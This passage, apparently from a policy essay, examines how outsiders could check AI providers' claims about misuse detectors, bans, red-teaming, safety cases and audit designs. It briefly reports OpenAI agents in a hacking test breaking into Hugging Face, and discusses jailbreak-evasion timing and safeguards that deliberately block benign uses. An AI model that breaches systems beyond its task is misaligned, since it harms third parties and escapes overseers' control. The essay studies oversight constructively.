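Neither test shows how often real users obtain harmful help. To measure that, outsiders would need to know what people with bad intentions ask for and how many of them keep rephrasing after a refusal, and only the companies' logs contain this information. Refusal test results also go out of date with each new model, but anyone can repeat the tests within the limits that providers' terms of service place on adversarial testing.

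### A detector blocks most attacks and little ordinary traffic

This claim combines two rates, recall and the false positive rate, and providers usually make it in a model's system card. Outsiders can sometimes measure both rates on their own requests, as SecureBio did for GPT-6 Astra, but not on real traffic.

Some statements in system cards are comparisons instead of rates. In its card for the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. This ranks the three sets of safeguards but doesn't show how often any of them blocks a legitimate user. If Anthropic improved Fable 5's detectors after launch, a customer who switched models later might not have noticed fewer false positives.

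In the card, Anthropic defines false positives more narrowly than usual, as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin and will continue to block some benign or borderline uses out of caution, according to the card. Read literally, the definition excludes a security trainer blocked because of this margin, since Anthropic intended the block. The company's false positive rate could therefore fall while the number of legitimate users it blocks rises.

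Outsiders can check how often a safeguard blocks harmless questions by sending some and counting the blocks. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a self-published study, does this with MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It uses Claude Opus 4.8 as a control, so if Opus answers a question that Fable 5 blocks, Fable's classifier probably caused the block. According to the study, Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model, so any measurement applies only to the day it was made.

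Exam questions also differ from ordinary traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector blocks 10% of virology questions and nothing else. A test with equal numbers of questions from all 57 subjects would give a false positive rate of about 0.18%. If one in 1,000 of the service's real questions were about virology, the true rate would be 0.01%. At a vaccine company where half the questions were about virology, it would be 5%. An outsider can measure the 10% well enough but can only guess the share of traffic on each subject, which the provider could calculate.

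Recall is harder to test because attackers adapt. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A single public demonstration could disprove the implied claim that none exists, but the lack of one is convincing only to the extent that people have looked. The rule of three does not apply because it assumes random cases, whereas a tester might fail 10,000 times and then find a wording that works on every request.

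Some providers test partly on real conversations without releasing them, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Readers can use the resulting scores to compare two versions of a model if both were given the same test. They can't check the labels or run another company's detector on the same conversations, and they must rely on the provider's description of how it chose them.

That choice can decide the result. A test built from an old detector's mistakes, like Sangfor's, would make almost any new detector look like an improvement. The new detector might even miss more misuse overall, because the test would contain none of the cases that the old one had caught. (Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this. The point is that an outsider couldn't tell from the score.)

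### The provider finds and bans people who misuse its service

Providers can easily show that they catch some offenders. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users wrote short comments and made political cartoons against US technology policy and tariffs. The users also edited work reports and sought help designing systems to monitor social media. An outsider could look for the cartoons online and perhaps confirm that the campaign existed, but only OpenAI can see the prompts and the links between accounts.

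Outsiders can't tell from published ban counts what share of offenders a provider catches, or how quickly, because the counts leave out everyone the provider missed. They sometimes learn about an individual case when a user commits a crime that the police investigate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported on one. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems detected the account of an 18-year-old, and the company banned it for violating its usage policy but did not refer the user to the police. According to Canadian police, the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026.

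This case partly supports OpenAI's claim. The company's systems had flagged a person who later turned out to be extremely dangerous, which is very strong evidence that the label was correct. But the ban did not prevent the attack. A safeguard can work as the provider describes without preventing harm, so a claim that accounts were banned is much weaker than a claim that harm was prevented. The public learned about the ban only after the attack, and from OpenAI.

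In an October post, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The police could in principle publish the precision of those referrals, as NCMEC could for child safety reports. To estimate how many threats OpenAI missed, someone would have to take a list of people the police already knew had planned violence, then check how many had used ChatGPT and how many of those the company had flagged.

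Such a list would be valuable because it would be compiled without the provider's detectors. But it would cover only misuse that ended in a police investigation, which leaves out most fraud. No such comparison is public.

### Serious misuse is rare or gives little help

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate", according to the newspaper (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It had no legal duty to do so, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

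OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons and that it alerts law enforcement when it considers a request a credible, real-world danger. It also said that it designs its models to decline harmful requests, evaluates their safety before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

The case involves real conversations from identifiable accounts, with experts' judgments on them, which is the kind of data outsiders lack. The public received only a newspaper's description, based partly on anonymous sources. "Hundreds" and "some" are too vague for even a rough estimate of how well the safeguards worked. If the experts read 400 exchanges, five accurate answers would mean ChatGPT rarely gave dangerous help, while 200 would mean it did so half the time. The period is also unclear, since Pearl places the requests in the summer of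 2025 and The Decoder dates them from that summer onward.

Such requests appear to be rare. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so a few hundred would be around one in a million. But this figure is a minimum, because it includes only the users OpenAI found or otherwise knew about. To support the claim that serious misuse is rare, OpenAI would also need to estimate how many it had missed, and at a rate of one in a million, that would take an enormous random sample. Rarity is also less reassuring for biological weapons than for phishing, because one success could be a catastrophe.

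Outsiders can separately investigate whether the answers gave much help, without any user data. They can ask experts to grade a model's answers, or compare how well beginners do on a harmless stand-in task with and without a chatbot. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that when other tests produced dangerous biological information, developers said that many of the tests had used older models and that the examples did not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm. Experts also cautioned that chatbots alone do not suddenly make complex biological weapons easy to produce.

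Pearl similarly thinks that, for now, reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models. This is a fair objection to treating an accurate answer as proof of danger. GAO's testers also received only information that was already available, but GAO estimated that the platforms still saved them weeks or months of work. How much that matters depends on whether a lack of time is what stops people from carrying out an attack, and the best-developed method for estimating the remaining risk is built around this question.

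### The remaining risk is low

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from misuse low. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. This one covers a hypothetical developer and one route to large-scale harm. It considers misuse by people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it defines an "attempt" as more than two weeks of trying.

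The developer first has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfill them, and the developer records how many hours each member spends evading safeguards. Whenever a member would have been banned, the developer adds time to their total instead, because actual bans would slow the test down. A separate team works out how long it takes to get a new account after a ban.

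A model then converts these hours into risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates the risk once with no AI assistant and once with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the first case uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, apparently by mistake.)

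In the formula, safeguards add a delay. If a task takes r requests and a person makes Q requests a day without safeguards, the work takes r/Q days. With safeguards, it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading them. The person still has the same chance of success but reaches it later, and some people will have given up by then.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the red team spends two hours evading safeguards for every hour of useful work. Work that would take one month without safeguards then takes three, and two months of work takes six.

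| Time invested | Share of attempts | Chance of success without safeguards | Chance of success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| 6 months | 10% | 10% | 3% |

With 100 attempts a year, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 3.1 to 0.6. If 0.1 successes would have happened without any AI, the safeguarded assistant adds 0.5 a year. A developer whose threshold is one added success a year could release it. With 300 attempts a year, the assistant would add 1.5 successes and exceed the threshold, although the red team's result would be the same. The outcome also depends on how long people keep trying. If all 100 people continued for six months, three would succeed despite the safeguards.

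Red-teaming supplies the tripling of time in this example, but not the number of attempts or how long people persist. The same split runs through the inputs to the whole safety case:

| Input | Source in the safety case | Can red-teaming supply it? | Would records of real misuse help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to evade safeguards | Red team | Yes | As a check on the red team |
| Time lost to bans | Separate red team, with experts judging illegal tactics | Mostly | Yes, by showing how fast banned users return |
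| Number of attempts a year | Experts | No | Yes, if the provider also knows its recall |
| Time people invest | Experts | No | Yes, from account histories |
| Whether the test requests are representative | Experts | No | Yes |
| Requests made per day | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities | No | Yes |
| Chance of success with an unsafeguarded assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities | No, but trials with volunteers could help | Only a little |
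| Chance of success without AI | Experts | No | No, past attacks are a better source |
| Damage per success | Experts | No | No, past attacks are a better source |

The exchanges in the Wall Street Journal's report would be useful for several of these rows. OpenAI could check how many of the hundreds of users pursued the subject for more than two weeks, how many requests they made in a day, and how they reacted when ChatGPT refused. Even a rough count would be better evidence than a survey of experts who have never seen such an account, but OpenAI would still have to adjust for the users it missed.

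Without such records, a developer can choose pessimistic values, as Clymer and colleagues do throughout. For example, they let the red team pick the easiest requests, whereas a real offender needs particular answers. They also warn that overly pessimistic estimates will raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily, and they call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. An outsider who disputes the developer's figure for the number of attempts cannot settle the disagreement, but can use the formula to see how much the result depends on that figure.

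The safety case's promise to fix weakened safeguards is easier to check from outside. Safeguards can weaken after release because many more people are looking for ways around them, so the hypothetical developer promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation, the risk crosses the threshold three months after someone discovers a jailbreak that works on every request, so a month is fast enough, though the three months depend on the parameters chosen for the example. If a real company made such a promise, outsiders could test whether published jailbreaks still worked a month later.

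The method does not suit everyday misuse well. Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm or when there are many routes to that harm, and both are true of phishing. A fraudster who needs one email may get it in a minute, so safeguards have no long series of requests to slow down.

### Can red-teaming make up for the missing data?

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that independent verification of AI companies' safety claims is "nearly impossible" because only the companies have the logs of user interactions, the reports of safety incidents and the internal test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, but it concludes only that low transparency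 makes independent study more difficult. It accepts that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets.

The main reply to Strauss and colleagues is that a worst-case test needs no user data. If skilled, well-paid testers spend months attacking a safeguard and fail, a novice with less time and money will probably fail too, whatever real novices type. If the testers succeed, as GAO's did, they have disproved a safety claim without the company's help.

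This reply is strong for refusals, where "nearly impossible" is clearly too pessimistic. It is also fairly strong for biological weapons, where an offender would need many answers over a long period. But it depends on the testers being the worst case. In the safety case, they must be more capable than the novices, have at least the same resources and information, and have no financial stake in the model's release. They also have to try the right requests. Experts can draw up a plausible list, but checking whether it leaves anything out requires comparing it with what real offenders ask, so some need for user data remains.

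For fraud, a worst-case test mostly confirms the known fact that a model will write a convincing password-phishing email for someone who asks politely, because a security trainer may need one. The more important measures are how many fraudsters use the service, how long they last before a ban, and how many honest customers the provider bans along with them. Red-teamers can time how long their own fake accounts survive, but they can't measure the other two, and Strauss and colleagues are largely right about those.

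Red-teaming also covers only the products that testers attack. GAO tested the four companies' platforms, but developers build many other products on the same models through an API. Strauss and colleagues point out that these products may lack the safeguards of the companies' own apps, and they found little or no published research on how widely developers add safeguards or how well those safeguards work. An outsider could test a few of these products but would have trouble listing the rest, while the model's provider has an account for every developer who uses its API.

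## How could outsiders test the detectors without publishing users' conversations?

Outsiders need companies' records to measure how much real misuse a detector catches, but nobody has to publish those records. Outsiders could work with conversations that users donate, read records on the company's premises, query the data, study aggregate summaries or label a random sample. They could also avoid users' records by staging misuse themselves. The most important difference between these arrangements is who picks the cases, because a company that picks them can make almost any detector look good.

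### Donated conversations

Many chatbot users can download their own history and give it to researchers. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Red Teaming* proposed that AI companies make this easier, and the University of Copenhagen's *Generative AI in the Wild* describes a pilot that collects young Danes' chatbot conversations through donations. Donors know where their chats are going, unlike people whose chats are collected from links they posted for a friend. A full history also shows months of one person's use, which most public datasets lack.

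But few fraudsters will donate conversations that show their fraud. The Center for Humane Technology makes the milder point that people eager to share their transcripts may not represent the public. Donations are therefore better for measuring false positives than missed misuse. For example, a hundred security trainers could donate their histories and ask the provider how many of their conversations it had flagged.

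Victims could supply some of the missing examples of misuse. Teenagers in social media research have already uploaded private Instagram messages and marked how safe the messages made them feel. Someone who lost money to a romance scam could similarly donate the scammer's messages, and AI providers could search their models' output for the same text. A provider that found matches could report how many of the accounts that generated them had already been flagged by its detectors. This would give a rough estimate of recall without revealing anything about any single account. The estimate would leave out scams that nobody noticed and messages that scammers rewrote before sending.

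### Reading records on the company's premises

With secure access, approved researchers read records on the company's computers and take away only their findings. The closest precedent concerns harmful acts by AI agents, not misuse by users. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the break-in. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

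OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used a particular message board. Some of these were also in the first set. The team then drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

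Researchers studying misuse could use the same check. If a company finds records by searching for known signs of fraud, comparing them with a random sample from another set of records can show how much the search missed.

The terms limited what METR could examine and publish. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered, and the two sides agreed not to cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. In return, METR could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it reported no such removals beyond those it marked in the text. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Because there was so much material, the team left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model.

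METR also says it was aware that a harsh experience could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argued that no report should be called independent when the company can redact it and refuse access next time. Another thought the report was much better than having only OpenAI's account.

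Both are right, but the scope limited the report more than the redactions did. OpenAI didn't need to remove any findings about its safeguards, because the team had agreed not to investigate them. Secure access could in principle produce excellent labels for misuse, since researchers could see account histories and payment links. But they could measure recall only if the contract also let them sample unflagged conversations.

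### Sending questions to the data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medicines, because evidence of side effects is scattered across insurers' and hospitals' records, which contain patients' private details. A 2007 law required the agency to set up a monitoring system with data on 100 million patients, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023). *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data* reports that the resulting system, Sentinel, covered 500.1 million patient identifiers by 2024.

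Sentinel doesn't pool these records. The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains that each organization keeps its own data and controls who can see it. All of them use a standard format, so the same program can run everywhere. The Sentinel Initiative describes four steps:

1. The FDA sends a study design to a coordinating center.
2. The center sends computer code to the organizations that hold relevant data.
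3. Each organization runs the code on its own records and returns de-identified results.
4. The center combines the results and sends them to the FDA.

The results are normally totals. Organizations send information about individual patients, without direct identifiers, only when a specific question requires it.

A regulator could send OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same program to run. For accounts that each company banned for fraud between January and June, the program could count how many the detectors flagged first and how many outside tips revealed. It could also calculate the typical delay between the first violation and the ban. Nobody outside the companies would read a message. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as fraud, a flag and an account, which might take longer than writing the code.

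The comparison with medicine is weakest for recall. A hospital records a heart attack whether or not anyone suspects a drug, so Sentinel can find side effects that nobody had noticed. A provider has no such record of a phishing email that its detectors missed, so a query can count only misuse that someone has already labeled, unless it also uses an outside list, such as fraud cases confirmed by banks.

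AI providers also have more to lose than hospitals do. A bad result in Sentinel mostly hurts the drug's maker, whereas an AI provider would be answering questions about its own failures. Even with less at stake, Sentinel's data holders had to be persuaded to take part voluntarily. According to *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons*, the FDA succeeded by giving them a role in creating the system. In exchange for their participation, it had to let them keep almost complete control of their data.

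### Grouped summaries

A language model can label conversations that no person has read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar answers and drops groups with too few conversations or accounts. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a last check removes any summary that still contains private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

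Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's detectors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. For each group of conversations, the team then compared the average score with the share that the detectors had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the team found that the detectors often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and that they wrongly flagged résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

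This came close to an audit, but Anthropic ran it and treated its own model's scores as correct. It also works only for common misuse. Tamkin and colleagues caution that Clio can't prove that a behavior is absent and isn't useful for finding rare behaviors, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

In 2026, Anthropic let METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, in a pilot described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Each used it to study its own questions across about 250,000 conversations and received only the grouped results. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. Two years earlier, Nicholas had found that AI companies offered researchers no way to learn which suspected risks were occurring.

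The three groups studied how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them, but none studied detectors. Their contracts let them publish results that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that might help people break its rules.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) points to several difficulties that a misuse study on the same terms would face. Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, and it left out business and API customers. It also altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study because they described how users had got around its safeguards. This precaution is sensible, but someone testing the safeguards would most want to see those groups.

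The wording of a question can also lead Claude to report misuse that isn't there. If researchers ask it to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, so Anthropic advises them to allow an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic's instructions to Claude also slightly favor summaries that clearly describe harmful behavior. Outsiders can't easily catch these errors because they can't read the conversations.

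Researchers also dispute how well the method protects privacy. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and the team couldn't identify anyone. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz argue in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) that this audit assumed too weak an attacker and that such systems need formal privacy guarantees.

A grouped summary can provide only limited information about rare misuse. For example, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% contained requests that broke its election rules. If that share refers to the whole sample, it amounts to five conversations. Chance alone could easily have produced two or eleven. If Claude wrongly flagged one legitimate conversation in 50,000, all five could be false alarms. The figure is still good evidence that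 such requests are rare on Claude.ai, at least in a form that Claude recognizes, but five cases would be far too few to measure a detector's recall.

### An audit by random sample

The most direct test is for an outside auditor to draw conversations at random, label them inside the company and compare the labels with the detectors' decisions. The design has to prevent the company from choosing the cases without letting the auditor choose them either. One version could work like this:

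1. The auditor and the company write down the claim they are testing, such as "our detectors flag at least 80% of conversations that seek help with fraud". They also fix the products, the version of the rules and the unit of counting, and publish the plan before anyone draws a sample.
2. Every week, the company lists the ID number of every conversation, along with whether a detector flagged it. It publishes a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single entry. The hash reveals nothing about the conversations, but it lets the auditor detect later changes.
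3. The auditor checks the list for gaps by comparing its length with billing and server records. The auditor also holds some conversations of its own from ordinary accounts and checks that they are on the list. If the list left out 5% of conversations at random, 60 planted ones would have about a 95% chance of revealing it.
4. A public random number, such as the result of a lottery drawn after the company has published the hashes, selects a recent week and then the conversations. The auditor can sample suspicious conversations more heavily and reweight the results.
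5. Two people label each conversation without knowing whether a detector flagged it, and a third settles disagreements. They start with a redacted version and open the original text or the account's history only when they can't decide without it.
6. The company reveals the detectors' decisions, and the auditor checks them against the hash and calculates the results.
7. The auditor publishes the counts, sample sizes, margins of error and share of traffic left out. The company can ask the auditor to remove personal details or information that would help offenders, but it can't change the counts or stop publication.

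Choosing the week afterward matters because a company that knew the dates in advance could make its detectors more sensitive for a few days. The draw also has to happen before the company deletes the conversations, so with 30-day retention it can cover at most the last four weeks.

The auditor still couldn't examine some traffic. For example, Anthropic will let some business customers keep their own records, which a sample drawn inside the company could miss. This traffic includes some misuse, since Anthropic has seen criminals steal business customers' login details. The auditor would need those customers' permission to examine their records, or would have to limit its conclusions to the traffic it could sample.

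The amount of labeling is another obstacle, since measuring recall for rare misuse can mean labeling 300,000 conversations. A model could label them first, and people could check only the ones it marked as misuse and a random sample of the rest. If the model marked 3,000 conversations and people also read 2,000 of the others, they would read 5,000, which would take one person about two weeks at a minute each. But even if they found no misuse among the 2,000, the 295,000 unread conversations could still contain more than 400 cases that the model missed. The auditor would therefore have to report the result as recall for misuse that the labeling model can recognize. The labeling model should also come from a different company than the detector, so that the two are less likely to miss the same cases.

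The strongest objection to such an audit is that strangers would read the private conversations of people who had done nothing suspicious. The survey described earlier suggests that strict protections would do little to change users' minds. Letting users opt out would respect their wishes but ruin the measurement, because fraudsters would be among the first to opt out. The auditor would also need a rule for what to do if it found a threat to someone's life. The auditor could pass the case to the company's safety team and still count it as one the detectors missed.

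These objections are good reasons to audit rarely and keep no text afterward, but weaker reasons never to audit. Providers' staff already read some conversations for safety, and a yearly audit of this kind would expose a few thousand more to people under strict controls. That exposure seems easier to justify for checking claims about fraud that costs people their savings than for checking claims about rude language.

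### Staged misuse from ordinary accounts

Testers can also create misuse themselves, using accounts that look ordinary, and count how many of those accounts the company catches. Nobody has to read a user's conversation, and the testers know the correct label for each account from the start.

Suppose the testers open 400 accounts with different payment cards and internet connections and use them for everyday tasks for a month. They then use half the accounts to follow fraud scripts that the company approved in advance, such as building a romance scam over several weeks. They use the other half for similar but legitimate work, such as writing phishing exercises for a security course. The testers give a third party a sealed list of the accounts beforehand, so they can't drop inconvenient results. Only a few people at the company know about the test, and they don't know which accounts belong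 to it.

If the company catches 140 of the 200 fraud accounts, its recall on these scripts is 70%, with a confidence interval of about 63% to 76%. If it also bans 10 of the 200 legitimate accounts, it wrongly bans about 5% of users whose work closely resembles fraud. The test would also show how long each account lasted, which the ban counts in transparency reports do not include.

The 70% applies only to the scripts, which may differ from real fraud, as other staged test sets do. A company could also tune its detectors to the scripts it had approved. To make this harder, the two sides could agree on 50 types of scam and then choose at random which ones the testers use.

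The main arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who sees the text? | Who chooses the cases? | Who labels them? | What can outsiders publish? | Can it measure recall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated conversations | Researchers | Donors | Researchers or donors | Findings, and excerpts if donors agree | Only roughly, through victims' messages |
| Secure access | Approved researchers | Usually the company | Researchers | Findings, after company review | Only if researchers can draw unflagged cases |
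| Query system | Nobody outside the company | The query, from existing records | The company, beforehand | Totals | Only with an outside list of misuse |
| Grouped summaries | A model | The company, by random draw | A model | Summaries and shares | Roughly, for common misuse |
| Random-sample audit | The auditor | A public random number | The auditor | Counts and margins of error | Yes, if the labels are good |
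| Staged misuse | Testers, who wrote it | Testers | Testers, beforehand | Share caught and time taken | Only for the staged cases |

The random-sample audit and the staged test complement each other. The audit uses real misuse, but reviewers have to label many conversations to find rare cases. The staged test can include as many rare cases as the testers can safely write.

### Permission to run these tests

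A tester who opens hundreds of accounts under false pretenses may break other terms of service besides the limits on adversarial testing. The company could ban or sue the testers, and in some countries they might face prosecution under computer crime laws. A written agreement with the company would remove most of this risk. In it, the company should authorize the scripts, promise not to take legal action against the testers or ban their other accounts, and guarantee their right to publish.

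The company can't give permission for everyone else. Testers would need a bank's consent before copying its login page, and they should send scam messages only to inboxes they control. Tests involving sexual images of children would still need government authorization. The police also need a contact who can quickly confirm that a referral concerns a test.

A law that protected good-faith testing, often called a safe harbor, would let outsiders run staged tests without the company's permission. They would learn less than they would with the company's cooperation, because a user sees refusals, warnings and bans but not flags raised silently. GAO's covert test had the same limitation. But the company couldn't decline the test or rule out embarrassing scripts, so the results might be more trustworthy.

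### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving researchers a right to companies' data. ChatGPT is now a designated service, and its additional obligations start in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that Article 40 will then give researchers two routes to data.

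Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national regulator can request data to study systemic risks in the EU and to assess how well the company reduces them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and threats to public security. A request for the error rates of OpenAI's fraud detectors could plausibly qualify, as could a request to label a sample in a secure environment. OpenAI could ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it would have to propose an alternative.

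Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible on the service, and researchers don't need vetting to use that data. This access is valuable on a social network, where posts are public, but on a chatbot it probably covers little beyond shared conversations and the catalog of custom versions.

It is even less certain whether Article 40(4) covers ordinary chats. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine because its search function had 159.1 million EU users, but many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that Snapchat's designation covers its social network but not its messaging. But they also see a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators reject that argument, researchers might get data about searches for scam websites but not about requests to write scam messages.

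The designation also requires OpenAI to undergo yearly independent audits. OpenAI will choose and pay the auditor. The audits will check whether the company complies with the law, which isn't the same as measuring recall, but an auditor could still ask how OpenAI calculated any error rate it reports.

Other laws focus more on catastrophic risks than on everyday misuse. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Developers who sign the Act's voluntary code of practice also agree to use outside evaluators, with exceptions, and not to retaliate against those who test in good faith. These provisions could protect researchers who test safeguards against biological weapons or major cyberattacks, but the code isn't aimed at ordinary fraud.

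California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Harm from misuse generally counts only if it is catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline. Neither law would require a provider to report a typical romance scam, even if its detectors had missed it for a year.

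Incident reports could help a little with measuring recall because they are prompted by harm rather than by a detector's flag. A regulator could check how many of the accounts involved had already triggered a detector. However, the thresholds for reporting are so high that there should be very few cases to check.

Governments can also test safeguards under private agreements. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute have both tested safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, sometimes with access that other outsiders don't have. The companies have described some of the weaknesses these tests found and said they fixed them. But the full agreements and most of the results remain unpublished, so readers can't tell what the testers were free to examine or what else they found.

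Apart from Article 40, outsiders who want to test a detector on real conversations mostly depend on a company agreeing to give them access. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for granting it in 2026, when no law required them to. But each company chose the outsiders and drew the data, and the investigators OpenAI chose had to leave its safeguards out of their study. A company that expects a bad result can decline, so even honest findings from companies that volunteer may make the industry's detectors look better than they are.
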